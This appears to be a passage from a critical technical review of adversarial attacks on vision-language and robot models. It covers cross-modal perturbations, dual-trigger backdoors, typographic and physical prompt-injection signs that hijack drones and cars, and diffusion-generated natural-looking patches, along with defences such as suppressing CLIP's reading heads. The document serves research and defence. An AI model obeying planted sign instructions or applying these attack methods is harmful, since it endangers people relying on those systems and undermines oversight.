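Yan and colleagues also don't explain what the rows and columns stand for in the cross-modal part of the results table, which lists the four suites along both and leaves the diagonal blank. They may have paired scenes from one suite with instructions from another. In that case many failures would need no adversarial change, because the robot may have been told to move something that wasn't there. Or they may have optimised the attack on one suite and tested it on the others, but then the diagonal would hold the easiest case, and they would have no obvious reason to leave it out. The first explanation also fits their remark that the robot sometimes succeeded when the adversarial scene and instruction still resembled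 the intended task. It is only an inference from the layout, but until someone clarifies what the table shows, the cross-modal figures can't support a claim of synergy.

Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking the match between words and image features is "sufficient and necessary" to make the robot fail. To show that it's necessary, they would have had to measure the mismatch in failures caused by patches, noise and text changes, and find it every time.

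### A universal attack on both inputs

A fair test of synergy would apply an image change and a text change separately, then apply the same two changes together, and then optimise them jointly. Fang and colleagues ran a similar test of their attack, Multi-Modal Adversarial Synergy (MMAS). They tried to make LLaVA-1.5 answer "I am sorry" to questions about generated images, and measured how similar its answers were to that phrase.

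| Version of the attack | Average similarity to the target |
|---|---|
| Image change only | 0.693 |
| Text change only | 0.681 |
| Both changes, without joint optimisation | 0.793 |
| Both changes, with joint optimisation | 0.872 |

Answers to clean inputs had a similarity score of 0.42. Adding a second change raised the score by about 0.10, and optimising the two changes together added another 0.08. Joint optimisation helped most on general questions about the image, where it raised the score from 0.710 to 0.854. This is better evidence for joint optimisation than anything in VLA-Fool, although it comes from one model and one set of images, and the scores measure similarity rather than how often the attack succeeds.

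MMAS covers the whole image with faint noise, made by tiling a small texture, instead of using a patch. It changes the text by adding a vector of limited length to the prompt's embeddings. MMAS uses the same noise and vector across images and prompts. Fang and colleagues call the attack black-box because they estimate gradients from queries, but someone who can only send queries to a chatbot can't add a vector to the prompt's embeddings.

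They attribute the synergy to an extra term in the loss:

L_total = L + λ * || g_image · g_text ||

The two g's are the gradients of the loss with respect to the image change and the text change, and λ is the weight of the term, here 0.1. The term's stated purpose is to align the two gradients so that the changes reinforce each other. However, the attacker minimises L_total, and minimising this term would push the overlap between the gradients towards zero. The image gradient also has an entry for every pixel value, while the text gradient has one for every embedding coordinate, so taking their product requires a conversion that the formula omits. The code may differ from the printed formula. The comparison above also doesn't isolate the term's effect, so the gain may come from optimising both changes on one loss.

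Fang and colleagues also tested images optimised on LLaVA against three commercial models. The success rate was 41.3% on Gemini 2.0, 37.9% on GPT-4o and 49.6% on Claude 3.5, while the earlier attack CroPA reached at most 8.5%. Commercial chat services don't accept embedding vectors, so the text change must have been left out or converted to ordinary words. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a joint attack works.

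In the main results, on MS COCO photographs with LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, MMAS beat one rival attack by exactly 0.050 and the other by exactly 0.080 on all four tasks. This pattern calls for caution because scores from separate experiments would normally vary more. Independent replication would help establish how large the advantage is.

### Redirecting the question through the image alone

An attacker who sticks a patch on a wall usually can't edit the prompt, so it would help them greatly if changing the image could also change how the model understands the user's words. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with an attack called CrossMPI. It leaves the user's question unchanged and adds noise to the image to try to make the model answer a different question.

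They began by looking for the layers where the language model combines the question with the picture. They asked the model to identify animals in pictures and trained a small classifier at each layer to name the animal from the layer's internal vectors, or hidden states. Then they froze the classifiers and changed the question. In MiniGPT-4 with the Vicuna language model, rewording the question made little difference in the middle layers, but asking about a plant instead of an animal cut accuracy by about 25% at layers 13 to 15, so the hidden states there depend on what the user is asking about.

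The attack's loss has three parts:

L = L_out + α * L_fuse + β * L_freq

L_out is the negative log-probability of the attacker's answer, given the unchanged question. L_fuse measures how far the hidden states at the selected layers are from those the model would have if it received the attacker's own question and picture. L_freq penalises fine-grained noise, which is easier to see and tends to work only on the model used for optimisation. The weights α and β balance the three terms. As in EOT, the loss is an average over several copies of the image, here the original and five versions with changes such as rotation or blur. The noise is strongest around the main object in the picture.

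In the tests, the attacker wanted the model to answer as if the user had asked which animal or object was in a picture of a sheep, a cat or a phone. Yang and colleagues optimised the noise on open models, tested it on others, and reported an average success rate of 66.36%. That figure uses the best source model for each target, which an attacker facing an unknown system couldn't pick in advance. The attack succeeded 81% to 96% of the time on BLIP-2 but only 13% to 29% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL, even though in the latter case the noise was optimised on the closely related Qwen2-VL.

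The best of the four rival attacks averaged 40.73%. It was designed to alter both the image and the text, but Yang and colleagues used it to alter only the image in this comparison. The result therefore doesn't show that changing the image alone works better than changing both.

It's also uncertain whether CrossMPI works by changing how the model reads the question. When the attack targeted the middle layers, 90.16% of images transferred to the Vicuna version of MiniGPT-4, compared with 89.20% for early layers and 87.25% for final layers. If the middle layers were where the attack redirected the question, the gap would likely be larger. L_out alone may account for much of the attack's success, since it directly rewards the attacker's answer, however the model arrives at it.

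The attack is still far from printable, because the attacker needs the exact image and question beforehand and the noise covers the whole image. SmoothVLM, a defence that combines the model's answers to several randomly masked copies of an image, cut the attack's success rate below 10% on every model tested.

### Backdoors that need a patch and a word

Joint attacks on a finished model exploit weaknesses it already has, but an attacker who takes part in training can add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays off until the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors that need two triggers at once: a small patch in the picture and a particular word at the start of the question. In their main example, the two triggers together make the model answer "wallet" to any question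 about any picture.

If all the tampered training examples contain both triggers, the model tends to learn only the word, which is the clearer signal. Walmer and colleagues therefore split the tampered examples, 1% of the training data, into three equal groups. The first group had both triggers and the false answer. The second had only the patch and the third had only the word, and both kept the right answer. This taught the model to ignore either trigger by itself.

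The patch was also difficult to design because the models of that period didn't process the picture directly. They received a list of objects from a separate detector, which the attacker couldn't modify and which might leave a plain coloured square off the list. Walmer and colleagues optimised the patch so that the detector would output a chosen object and attribute, and the best patch made it output purple flowers. Each side of the patch was a tenth as long as the picture's shorter side, so the patch covered at most 1% of the picture.

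With this patch, the backdoor worked on 98.29% of inputs that had both triggers, 0.22% with only the patch and 1.09% with only the word. If the two triggers acted independently, they would succeed together about 1.3% of the time, so the effect here depends on the combination. Accuracy on normal inputs was 60.70%, almost the same as the 60.75% of an untampered model. The purple-flower patch was the best of five optimised patches. Averaged over all five, the backdoor worked on 91.60% of inputs with both triggers, 0.10% with only the patch and 7.41% with only the word. A plain magenta square did worse, at 78.47% with both triggers and 22.69% with only the word.

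Walmer and colleagues added the second trigger for secrecy, because a user is much less likely to produce both triggers by accident and notice something odd. It doesn't make the backdoor stronger, since a backdoor triggered by the word alone worked every time, and one triggered by the optimised patch alone worked 97.28% of the time. The second trigger also did little to hide the tampering from someone who has the weights, though the tampering was hard to detect there with either one trigger or two. Simple classifiers that looked for signs of tampering in the last layer scored 0.60 for models with an optimised patch and a word, and 0.61 for models with a word alone, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

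## Patches that carry readable words

A typographic patch works because the model reads the words on it, so the attacker may not need to optimise any pixels. In an example from *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), CLIP labels a picture of a cat as a goose once the word "Goose" appears on it. Goh and colleagues described this weakness in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021).

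The weakness follows from CLIP's training on captioned pictures. When a caption repeats the words on a shop front or a book cover, reading them helps the encoder match the picture to the caption. The encoder therefore learns both to recognise objects and to read, and both abilities contribute to the same summary vector. In an invented example of a cat picture with "goose" written on it, the cat's shape adds 3 units in the direction of "cat", and the written word adds 4 units in the perpendicular direction of "goose". The combined vector is 5 units long, so its cosine is 3/5 = 0.6 with "cat" and 4/5 = 0.8 with "goose". CLIP chooses the wrong label, although the encoder still represents the cat.

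A false label on a patch can change what a VLM recognises, while a written instruction can change what it does, but only if the language model treats words in the picture as a command. A model can read an instruction correctly without following it, so a defence that restores recognition may not stop attacks that use instructions.

### Which attention heads carry the word

Each attention layer in a vision transformer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads. Besides the tokens for parts of the image, CLIP's image encoder has a class token, which collects information from them layer by layer and becomes the image's summary vector. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that copy written words into the class token.

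Researchers overlaid a wrong label at a random place on photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class dataset. They then trained two simple classifiers on the class token's vector at every layer of several CLIP models, one to name the object and one to name the written word. The object classifier improved gradually across layers. The word classifier did badly in the first half of the network, improved abruptly in the second half, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer of every model.

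This locates the layers where the word arrives, but not the heads that bring it. To find those, Hufe and colleagues added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated for each head

share on text = (class token's attention to image tokens with text) / (its attention to all image tokens)

In ViT-B, a few heads had unusually high shares, all of them in the second half of the network. Hufe and colleagues then tested heads one by one, starting with the highest share. They switched each head off by zeroing what it added to the class token, and kept it off only if this improved accuracy on the photographs with wrong labels. The search stopped when accuracy on unaltered photographs would have dropped by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had failed to help. It left 8 of the 144 heads switched off in ViT-B, 29 of 288 in ViT-L, and 26 of 576 in the largest model.

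Switching off these heads raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 photographs with wrong labels written on them by 17 to 22 percentage points. The "22.06%" in the abstract is the gain in percentage points on ViT-G, from 46.70% to 68.76%. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-100 photographs changed by less than one point. The defence also raised accuracy on RTA-100, a separate set of 1,000 typographic attacks, for example from 54.4% to 71.0% on ViT-L. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, written labels cut accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads chosen for that model raised it to 81.4%.

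Hufe and colleagues also varied the attention in the chosen heads. They fixed the class token's attention to itself at α and scaled its attention to the image tokens to add up to 1 - α. Suppose a head originally gives 0.2 to the class token, 0.6 to the text and 0.2 to the object. With α = 0.6, the text gets 0.3 and the object 0.1. Raising α made the model less likely to choose the written label over the object, and lowering it had the opposite effect. Because the images stayed the same, this is good evidence that these heads cause the error.

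### Finding the heads without labels

The search in *Dyslexify* needs labelled photographs because it checks accuracy after each head. Liu and colleagues avoid the need for labels by training a dictionary for each head. The dictionary is a large set of features, a few of which add up to the head's output at any one time. They then look at the pictures that activate each feature most strongly. Pictures that activate a feature for Siamese cats resemble one another, whereas those that activate a feature for a word may share only the writing.

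Liu and colleagues' Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of those pictures. If a head's features score more than one standard deviation below the average for its layer, they treat the head as a reading head and set α to 1, which stops it from passing anything from the image to the class token. They found similar heads in the late layers using a second score, which measures how much attention to an added strip of text would strengthen each feature.

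The abstract reports an improvement of up to 46.9% for an accuracy loss of up to 1%. The first figure is again in percentage points and comes from the best single case, ViT-H/14 on the Disentangling collection, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. The 1% loss is an average over five models, but the largest, ViT-bigG/14, lost 3.3 points on clean photographs. Averages over the five models give a fairer comparison with Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that adds a learned token to the text prompt.

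| Defence | Clean photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Clarity Score, gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The printed percentages suggest that the methods weren't all tested on the same images. On Disentangling, the new method's results fit 160 images, while those for Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix fit 180. On PAINT, the sets seem to have had 110 and 103 images. The difference in images probably doesn't explain the new method's lead on Disentangling. Hufe and colleagues' published results for Dyslexify average 70.7% there. Even if Dyslexify had failed on all 20 extra images, its rate on the other 160 would be only 79.5%, still below the new method's 82.4%. On PAINT,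 the new method and Dyslexify tie.

The gated version suppresses a reading head only when its output would be unusually strong for a picture without text. This nearly eliminates the drop in performance on clean photographs but weakens the protection. It also needs labels, because Liu and colleagues chose the threshold by measuring accuracy on attacked photographs.

As a control, they suppressed the same number of random late heads, in 20 draws per model. The average change in accuracy on attacked photographs ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, and clean accuracy fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points. Suppressing the chosen heads raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points on a similar set of attacked photographs. On the largest model, though, the best random draw raised it by 12.6 points, almost as much as suppressing the chosen heads.

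The heads respond more to how writing looks than to what it means. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the second score ranked the heads of ViT-B/16 in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.98. For ViT-H/14, the correlation was 0.79.

### The cost of suppressing the reading heads

Removing the attention heads that CLIP uses to read text makes it worse at recognizing words. Hufe and colleagues tested this on IIIT5K, a collection of photographed words, by having CLIP pick the right word from a list. Accuracy dropped by between 8 and 30 percentage points, depending on the model and the length of the list. With the short list, ViT-L fell from about 66% to 35.5%. They recommend the altered models only where the danger from hostile text outweighs the value of reading. Liu and colleagues left this problem to future work.

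Hufe and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, which runs a text detector on each picture and blurs whatever it finds. On the main test, which used photographs with wrong written labels, this raised ViT-G's accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 68.8% for Dyslexify. Blurring did better on all five models and changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. It has to process every picture, whereas Dyslexify adds no work after the initial search for heads to switch off. But on this evidence, someone who only wants protection from written labels has little reason to prefer Dyslexify.

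Neither group tested an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs attacks to defeat it. Hufe and colleagues say such a test isn't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to choose words. That argument is weak, since an attacker can try many words, colours and fonts and keep those that work. Liu and colleagues say warped letters, handwriting and very low contrast could plausibly get around their defence.

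The evidence for full VLMs is also much thinner. Protecting the class token isn't enough in a VLM such as LLaVA, because the text can still reach the language model through the image tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore set the whole output of the selected heads to zero and tested Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 on RIO-Bench, with 3,166 questions about pictures at each difficulty level. Accuracy rose by about one point on Gemma 3 and modestly on Qwen3-VL. For the InternVL3.5 model they examined most closely, the number of correct answers changed by at most three. On Gemma 3, suppressing random heads helped about as much as suppressing the selected ones, except on the hardest questions, where suppressing the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers.

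In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe the gains on RIO-Bench from a related method as substantial. The method tests random directions in each head's output instead of training a dictionary. The results with random heads on Gemma 3 suggest caution, because a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show that the method found the heads responsible.

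### Searching for wording and colours

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) treats finding words that change a machine's decision as a search problem. In one example, a driving model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go ahead, but followed the sign when the same word appeared in different colours.

They assume that the attacker can query the target model and knows the written instructions its operator gave it, but can't see its weights. The sign replaces part of the image through the same masking formula as any other patch. The attacker looks for the wording and colours that maximise

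number of training images for which the model's answer = the attacker's target

In the first of the search's two stages, a language model proposes short phrases. The attacker pastes each one onto the training images in plain, high-contrast colours and tells the language model how often the phrase worked, so that later proposals can improve. This stage produces at most ten phrases.

The second stage searches over phrases and colours together. The letters and the background each have three colour channels with 256 levels, so ten phrases allow 256^6 * 10, or about 2.8 quadrillion, combinations. Burbano and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, a random search that tries a sample of combinations, keeps the best, and then samples more often near those. They say an attacker could also optimise font, size and position, but their experiments varied only wording and colours, to save queries.

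They tested the signs on three tasks. A drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, and the attacker put a sign on the crowded one. DriveLM, a driving system, had to choose a manoeuvre after answering questions about six camera images. CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, had to decide whether a car belonged to a particular police department, and the attacker put false markings on a civilian car. The table gives the share of images that produced the attacker's target answer, counting only images not used in the search.

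| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The paper reports a maximum success rate of 93% in its conclusion and 95.5% in its introduction. The highest average in the main results is 92.5%, for InternVL2.5 on the tracking images used in the search, and it drops to 66.5% on new images. Without a sign, InternVL2.5 already gave the attacker's answer on a third of the new driving images, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. All the image sets together contain just over 100 images.

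Burbano and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than appearance. The landing attack on GPT-4o succeeded 6.3% of the time with poorly chosen words and optimised colours, 25.5% with phrases from the list in plain colours, and 72.8% with both stages. Part of the last increase may come from a better phrase rather than from colour, because the plain-colour test used every phrase on the list, while the full search could select the best one.

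A sign optimised for one landing image at a time did better on that image, at 84.4%, but reached only 48.4% on new ones. On the images used for CHAI's search, SceneTAP, an earlier method that plans a sign for each image separately, reached 6.3% on landing and 77.0% on tracking with GPT-4o.

For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues printed signs meant to make the model drive on and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car. A second robot blocked the way, so the correct decision was to stop. They varied the light and the positions of the obstacle and the sign. GPT-4o chose to proceed in 4.3% of cases with no sign, 87.8% with the sign on the obstacle, and 92.5% with the sign beside it. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%.

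Burbano and colleagues describe this as hijacking in a closed loop, but they scored the model's answers to photographs, and they don't say how many photographs they took. Their comparison without an attack had no sign, so the test lacks a control with a blank or harmless one. Their simulated landing test is closed-loop, because the drone flies to the roof the model picks. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. A sign claiming that the cluttered roof was safe diverted it in 92% of runs, but they don't give the number of runs.

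They also tried an ordinary adversarial patch, optimised with full access to the VLM LLaVA-1.6. It forced the unsafe landing 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image, and 40% of the time when it covered 64%. This is only weak evidence that words work better than optimised pixels, because the words were tested on other models. In *Image Hijacks*, a fixed patch of similar size did far better on an earlier LLaVA, although its task was simpler.

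### A sign for any question

The Physical Prompt Injection Attack by Ling and colleagues requires no access to the deployed system and no knowledge of the user's question, but the attacker needs to know the name the system has been given. In a small trial, the researchers gave four chatbots a name and showed them pictures containing an instruction. All four followed the instruction when it was addressed to their own name, some followed it when it mentioned no name, and none followed it when it was addressed to a different name.

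The attacker first has a language model write about 100 candidate instructions that include the name. A computer pastes each one onto a picture of an ordinary object, such as a paper bag, and places the object in a scene at random positions and angles. An open model, Llama 3.2 11B, then reads the text back. For each candidate, the attacker calculates

reading loss = - average over pasted images of log Pr( correct text | image )

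and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss. This selects the most legible instruction, not necessarily the most persuasive one. Ling and colleagues found that instructions with a lower reading loss tended to succeed more often on the target models. The attacker also uses CLIP's attention, averaged over several frames, to choose a prominent place where someone could realistically leave the object.

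Ling and colleagues tested ten models in simulated streets and buildings, using more than 100 user requests that covered questions, task planning and navigation. The attack's success rate averaged 79.5% over the 60 combinations of model, task and simulator, and ranged from 16% to 98%. It never exceeded 35% against Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they attribute to that model's poorer reading. They counted an attack as successful if the target word appeared anywhere in the answer. This rule favors the attacker, because a model that quotes the sign while refusing to obey it would also count, and a word like "stop" can appear in ordinary directions.

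The attack's success depends heavily on how large the sign appears in the image. On GPT-4o in the simulated city, it succeeded 92% of the time when the object covered 13% of the image, 84% at 5%, and 8% at 3%. An object's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance, so doubling the distance reduces 13% coverage to about 3%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate had already fallen from 72% to 22% when the object covered 9%. Viewing angle also affected the results in the city, where the success rate from 60 degrees to the side was 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on the larger Llama 3.2 model.

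For the physical test, Ling and colleagues put a camera on a ground vehicle and gave the vehicle navigation tasks. The attack succeeded 80% of the time on the larger Llama 3.2 model and 92% to 98% of the time on five others. They report success rates above 80% across changes in distance, text rotation and lighting, and with motion blur. The six models didn't include Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had been the most resistant in simulation.

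These rates can't be compared directly with CHAI's. Burbano and colleagues count a success only when the model makes the particular decision the attacker wants, while Ling and colleagues accept any answer containing the target word. Burbano and colleagues also let the attacker query the model many times, whereas Ling and colleagues give the attacker far less information. Newer generations have since replaced the models used in both studies.

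### Signs a machine should obey

A robot or car can't ignore all writing. Burbano and colleagues mention road workers who direct traffic with signs, which self-driving cars already struggle to follow. Blurring all text would remove these signs along with the attacker's, and switching off the reading heads would make the workers' signs harder for the machine to read. Requiring proof of who issued an instruction works for a closed group, such as a household with a smart speaker, but not on a public street or in a disaster zone, where the machine may have to follow a stranger's instructions.

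An attacker's sign can also override a genuine one. In one example from Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o recognised a real stop sign and recommended stopping. After they attached their own sign to a roadside structure, it recommended a left turn instead.

The naming trial by Ling and colleagues suggests that models already distinguish between instructions, since all four ignored an instruction addressed to someone else. But a name is a poor test of authority, because a commercial assistant's name is usually public and anyone can print it on a bag.

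Burbano and colleagues propose that the machine should judge whether an instruction is appropriate given its physical state, surroundings and task. They don't build or test such a system, and one of their results shows why it would be difficult. In the robot test, GPT-4o had the information it needed to reject the instruction but gave the sign more weight. It noted that moving forward could cause a collision, then took the sign as a reason to think moving was safe.

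A useful test of a remedy would measure how often the machine follows hostile signs and how often it follows genuine ones, in the same scenes and with similar wording. Attack success rates alone can't show whether the remedy solves this problem, because a car that ignored every sign would reduce them to zero but would also drive past a road worker's stop sign.

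## Using generative models to make patches look natural

Someone may notice and remove a sign that gives a machine written orders that people can read, or a patch optimised pixel by pixel, which usually looks like garish noise. Researchers have therefore used image generators to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog on a T-shirt. Most of these patches targeted object detectors or classifiers, which don't read language, and the detector results from 2023 and 2024 are now dated. Researchers have since used the same techniques against robot models that follow written instructions.

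### Searching a generator's inputs

An ordinary patch attack looks for the pixels p that minimise L_attack(p). A generator G turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a picture, so the attacker can search over codes instead:

minimise L_attack( G(z) ) + λ * R(z)

R(z) is a penalty that grows as z leaves the range of codes from which G produces natural pictures, and λ sets its weight. The attack backpropagates the gradient from the victim model through the generator to the code. It also searches over fewer numbers than an attack that optimizes pixels directly. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, represents a 512 by 512 pixel picture, which has 786,432 colour values, with a code of 16,384 numbers.

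Attackers have used two kinds of generator. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network learns to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real photographs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, and a text prompt can guide the process. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed representation of the picture, which it converts to pixels at the end.

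To search a GAN's latent space, the attacker draws a random code, generates a picture from it, and pastes the picture onto the people in a set of training photographs. A detector then outputs a confidence score for each person. The attacker adjusts the code to lower those scores, generates a new picture, and repeats. Hu and colleagues made patches this way in 2021, and *Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) used them as its main baseline.

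Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, ran a similar search with a diffusion model trained on about 5,000 photographs of cats. Such a model expects starting noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attack adjusts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the noise, and penalises any departure from those values:

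R = ( μ² + σ² - log σ² - 1 ) / 2

The penalty is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and rises to 0.5 when μ = 1. (The paper prints μ in place of μ². That version would reward ever more negative means, so it is presumably a misprint.)

The cat patch cut the YOLOv2 detector's average precision from 100 to 11.7. The score starts at 100 because the detector's own results on clean photographs are used as the correct answers. In the physical test, people held a patch printed on cardboard 2 to 3 metres from a phone camera, and the attack succeeded 75% of the time indoors. The detector also recognised the patch as a cat. Chen and colleagues count this as a success, but detecting a cat at chest height could also alert a camera system's operator to the wearer.

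### Steering a diffusion model's denoising

Lin and colleagues treated the patch as a picture and passed it through Stable Diffusion again in every round. They generated the first version from a short prompt, such as the name of an animal. Each round then had four steps:

1. Add noise to the patch until it is about halfway to pure noise.
2. Remove the noise in three large steps, using the same prompt.
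3. Paste the result onto people in training photographs and measure the detector's confidence in the person it detects most clearly.
4. Follow the gradient back through the denoising and adjust the patch to lower that confidence.

The noise gives the search new directions to try. When Lin and colleagues went less than 30% of the way to pure noise, the patches resembled those from the GAN. Beyond 70%, the gradient faded, and the pictures looked good but were not shaped by the attack. They therefore stayed between 40% and 60%. They also found that without the prompt, a patch could be equally effective only if it no longer looked natural.

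In the physical test, two people wore T-shirts with a 40 by 30 centimetre print and moved around about two metres from a webcam. The detector's scores for them were between 22.7 and 28.8 in four scenes.

### Altering a chosen picture

*BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024) lets the attacker start from any picture and cut it to any shape. A mask marks the part to keep, and a plain colour replaces the background. BadPatch then uses inversion, which runs the denoising backwards, to find a noisy code from which Stable Diffusion would produce the chosen picture. Small errors build up along the way, so it corrects the path at every step by adjusting the embedding of an empty prompt.

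The inversion stops after 25 of the usual 50 steps, because a small change to a fully noised code can produce a very different picture. The computer then adds a change δ to the halfway code, denoises it, applies the mask, and pastes the patch onto clothing in training photographs. It adjusts δ to lower the detector's confidence. Each number in the code can change by at most 0.5, and the numbers outside the mask stay fixed. The gradient calculation skips the denoising network to save memory, so each adjustment only approximates the best direction.

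Wang and colleagues attacked eleven detectors and report results comparable to those of the best patches not designed to look natural. They also printed nine designs on T-shirts and published 1,131 photographs of people wearing them, for training and testing defences. An attacker can reuse a finished patch as the starting picture. This strengthens the attack but moves the style further from the original. The limit of 0.5 applies to each pass separately, so repeated passes get around it.

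### Prompting a text-to-image model

Sato and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker may not need to optimise anything. Their method, NDDA, uses a text-to-image model to generate a familiar object with some features changed, such as a stop sign in the wrong colour or shape. The attacker hopes that people will no longer take the result for a stop sign but a detector still will, because generated pictures keep subtle features that detectors use and people can't make sense of. Unlike the T-shirt patches, which hide a person, NDDA makes a detector report a sign that isn't there.

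*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of diffusion-based attacks and defences, separates attacks that use a diffusion model's gradients from those that use the model only to generate images. NDDA belongs to the second group. Its attacker needs only a way to generate images, without access to the detector's weights or queries to the detector.

Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AngleRoCL*, found that these patches lose much of their effect when seen from the side. They generated 50 patches for each of 15 prompts and simulated views of each patch at every degree across a half circle. For most prompts, the detector's confidence was highest head-on and fell towards the sides. They also tried adding to ordinary stop-sign prompts a request for a sign that detectors can recognise from many angles. This lowered the success rate, averaged over angles and five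 detectors, from 60.4% to between 34.3% and 49.9%, depending on where the request appeared in the prompt.

AngleRoCL gets around this by learning a new word. Ji and colleagues added a made-up word to the prompts and adjusted only its embedding, with every other part of the text-to-image model frozen. In each training step, the computer puts the word into a prompt, generates a patch, warps it to simulate a viewing angle θ of up to 75 degrees to either side, and runs the detector YOLOv5. The loss is

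L(θ) = 10 * max( 0.8 - c(θ), 0 )

where c(θ) is the detector's confidence that it sees a stop sign. If the confidence is 0.9 head-on and 0.3 at 60 degrees, the losses are 0 and 5, so training concentrates on the angles at which the patch fails. After 50,000 steps, anyone with the embedding can add the word to a prompt and generate new patches without further optimisation. Training does need YOLOv5's gradients, so AngleRoCL is gradient-free only for people who use the finished word.

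The digital test covered six street scenes. For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed patches on A4 office paper, put them up beside a road, and photographed them from 15 angles up to 70 degrees to either side. The table gives the success rate averaged over all angles and five detectors. MAGIC is a related method that uses language-model agents to fit a patch to its scene.

| Patch | Digital | Printed |
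|---|---|---|
| Classic pixel patch | 5.5% | 0% |
| NDDA | 23.8% | 28.4% |
| NDDA with the learned word | 36.0% | 51.8% |
| MAGIC | 26.3% | 22.7% |
| MAGIC with the learned word | 32.5% | 65.9% |

The learned word helped on every detector in the printed test. With NDDA patches, it helped most on YOLOv5, where the rate rose from 15.2% to 60.8%, compared with 22.4% to 42.2% on the newer YOLOv10. Printing usually weakens a patch, but three of the four generated kinds did better when printed. Selection may be part of the reason, because Ji and colleagues "carefully selected" the 25 matched pairs they printed. They also trained on only nine angles, all horizontal, and did not test views from above or below.

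The learned word may also undo some of the disguise. Among the comparison words, its embedding was closest to "red", and it was closer to "circle" than to "square" or "triangle". The similarities are weak (0.11 for "red", only slightly more than for "green" or "blue"). But if the word makes patches redder and rounder, people will also see them as stop signs more easily, and it is then hardly a mistake for a detector to label them that way. Human ratings would have helped settle this, but the main evaluation relies on detector success rates.

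### A generator trained for one target class

The methods so far use existing generators, but *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) trains one to turn an ordinary seed patch into an adversarial one for a chosen class. The paper describes the generator as a conditional GAN that takes the input image into account, which would let the patch match its surroundings. In the printed algorithm, however, the generator receives only the seed patch, and the image determines only where the patch goes. The algorithm also omits the defining part of a GAN, a second network that evaluates the generator's output.

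The training loss has three terms. One pushes the prediction toward the target class, one keeps the patch's pixels close to the seed's, and one keeps its features, as extracted by the older classifier VGG16, close to the seed's. A separate ResNet-50 produces a heat map of the regions that matter most for the target class, and the patch goes on the hottest spot.

With this placement, a 64-by-64-pixel patch, covering about 8% of the image, succeeded more than 99.5% of the time on six ImageNet classifiers and about 95% to 99% of the time on three traffic-sign classifiers. Placement made a large difference for smaller patches. On ViT-B/16, a 32-by-32 patch succeeded 98.4% of the time at the hottest spot and 2.7% of the time at a random one. Kazoom and colleagues did not test the patches physically.

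These figures need independent confirmation. The appendix counts any wrong label as a success, but ViT-B/16 already mislabels 22% of images without a patch, so a success rate of 2.7% is hard to explain. In the comparison with earlier attacks, the patch produces the target class more often (99.98%) than any error (99.83%). The paper also calls the attack black-box, although the algorithm trains the generator with the gradient of a loss on the victim's output, which normally requires the victim's weights.

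### DURA and robot models

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (August 2026) extends diffusion patches to vision-language-action models with an attack called DURA. A robot action such as staying still has no typical appearance, unlike a dog or a stop sign, and the images that lead to it depend on the instruction and the scene. DURA therefore optimises one patch over many camera frames and instructions.

The attacker encodes an ordinary picture and adds noise up to the halfway point, much as in BadPatch. A normal denoising run from the same picture provides a reference code for every step. The attack then repeats three operations until the noise is gone:

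z_mix = 0.8 * z + 0.2 * z_reference

u = one denoising step applied to z_mix

new z = u - s * g

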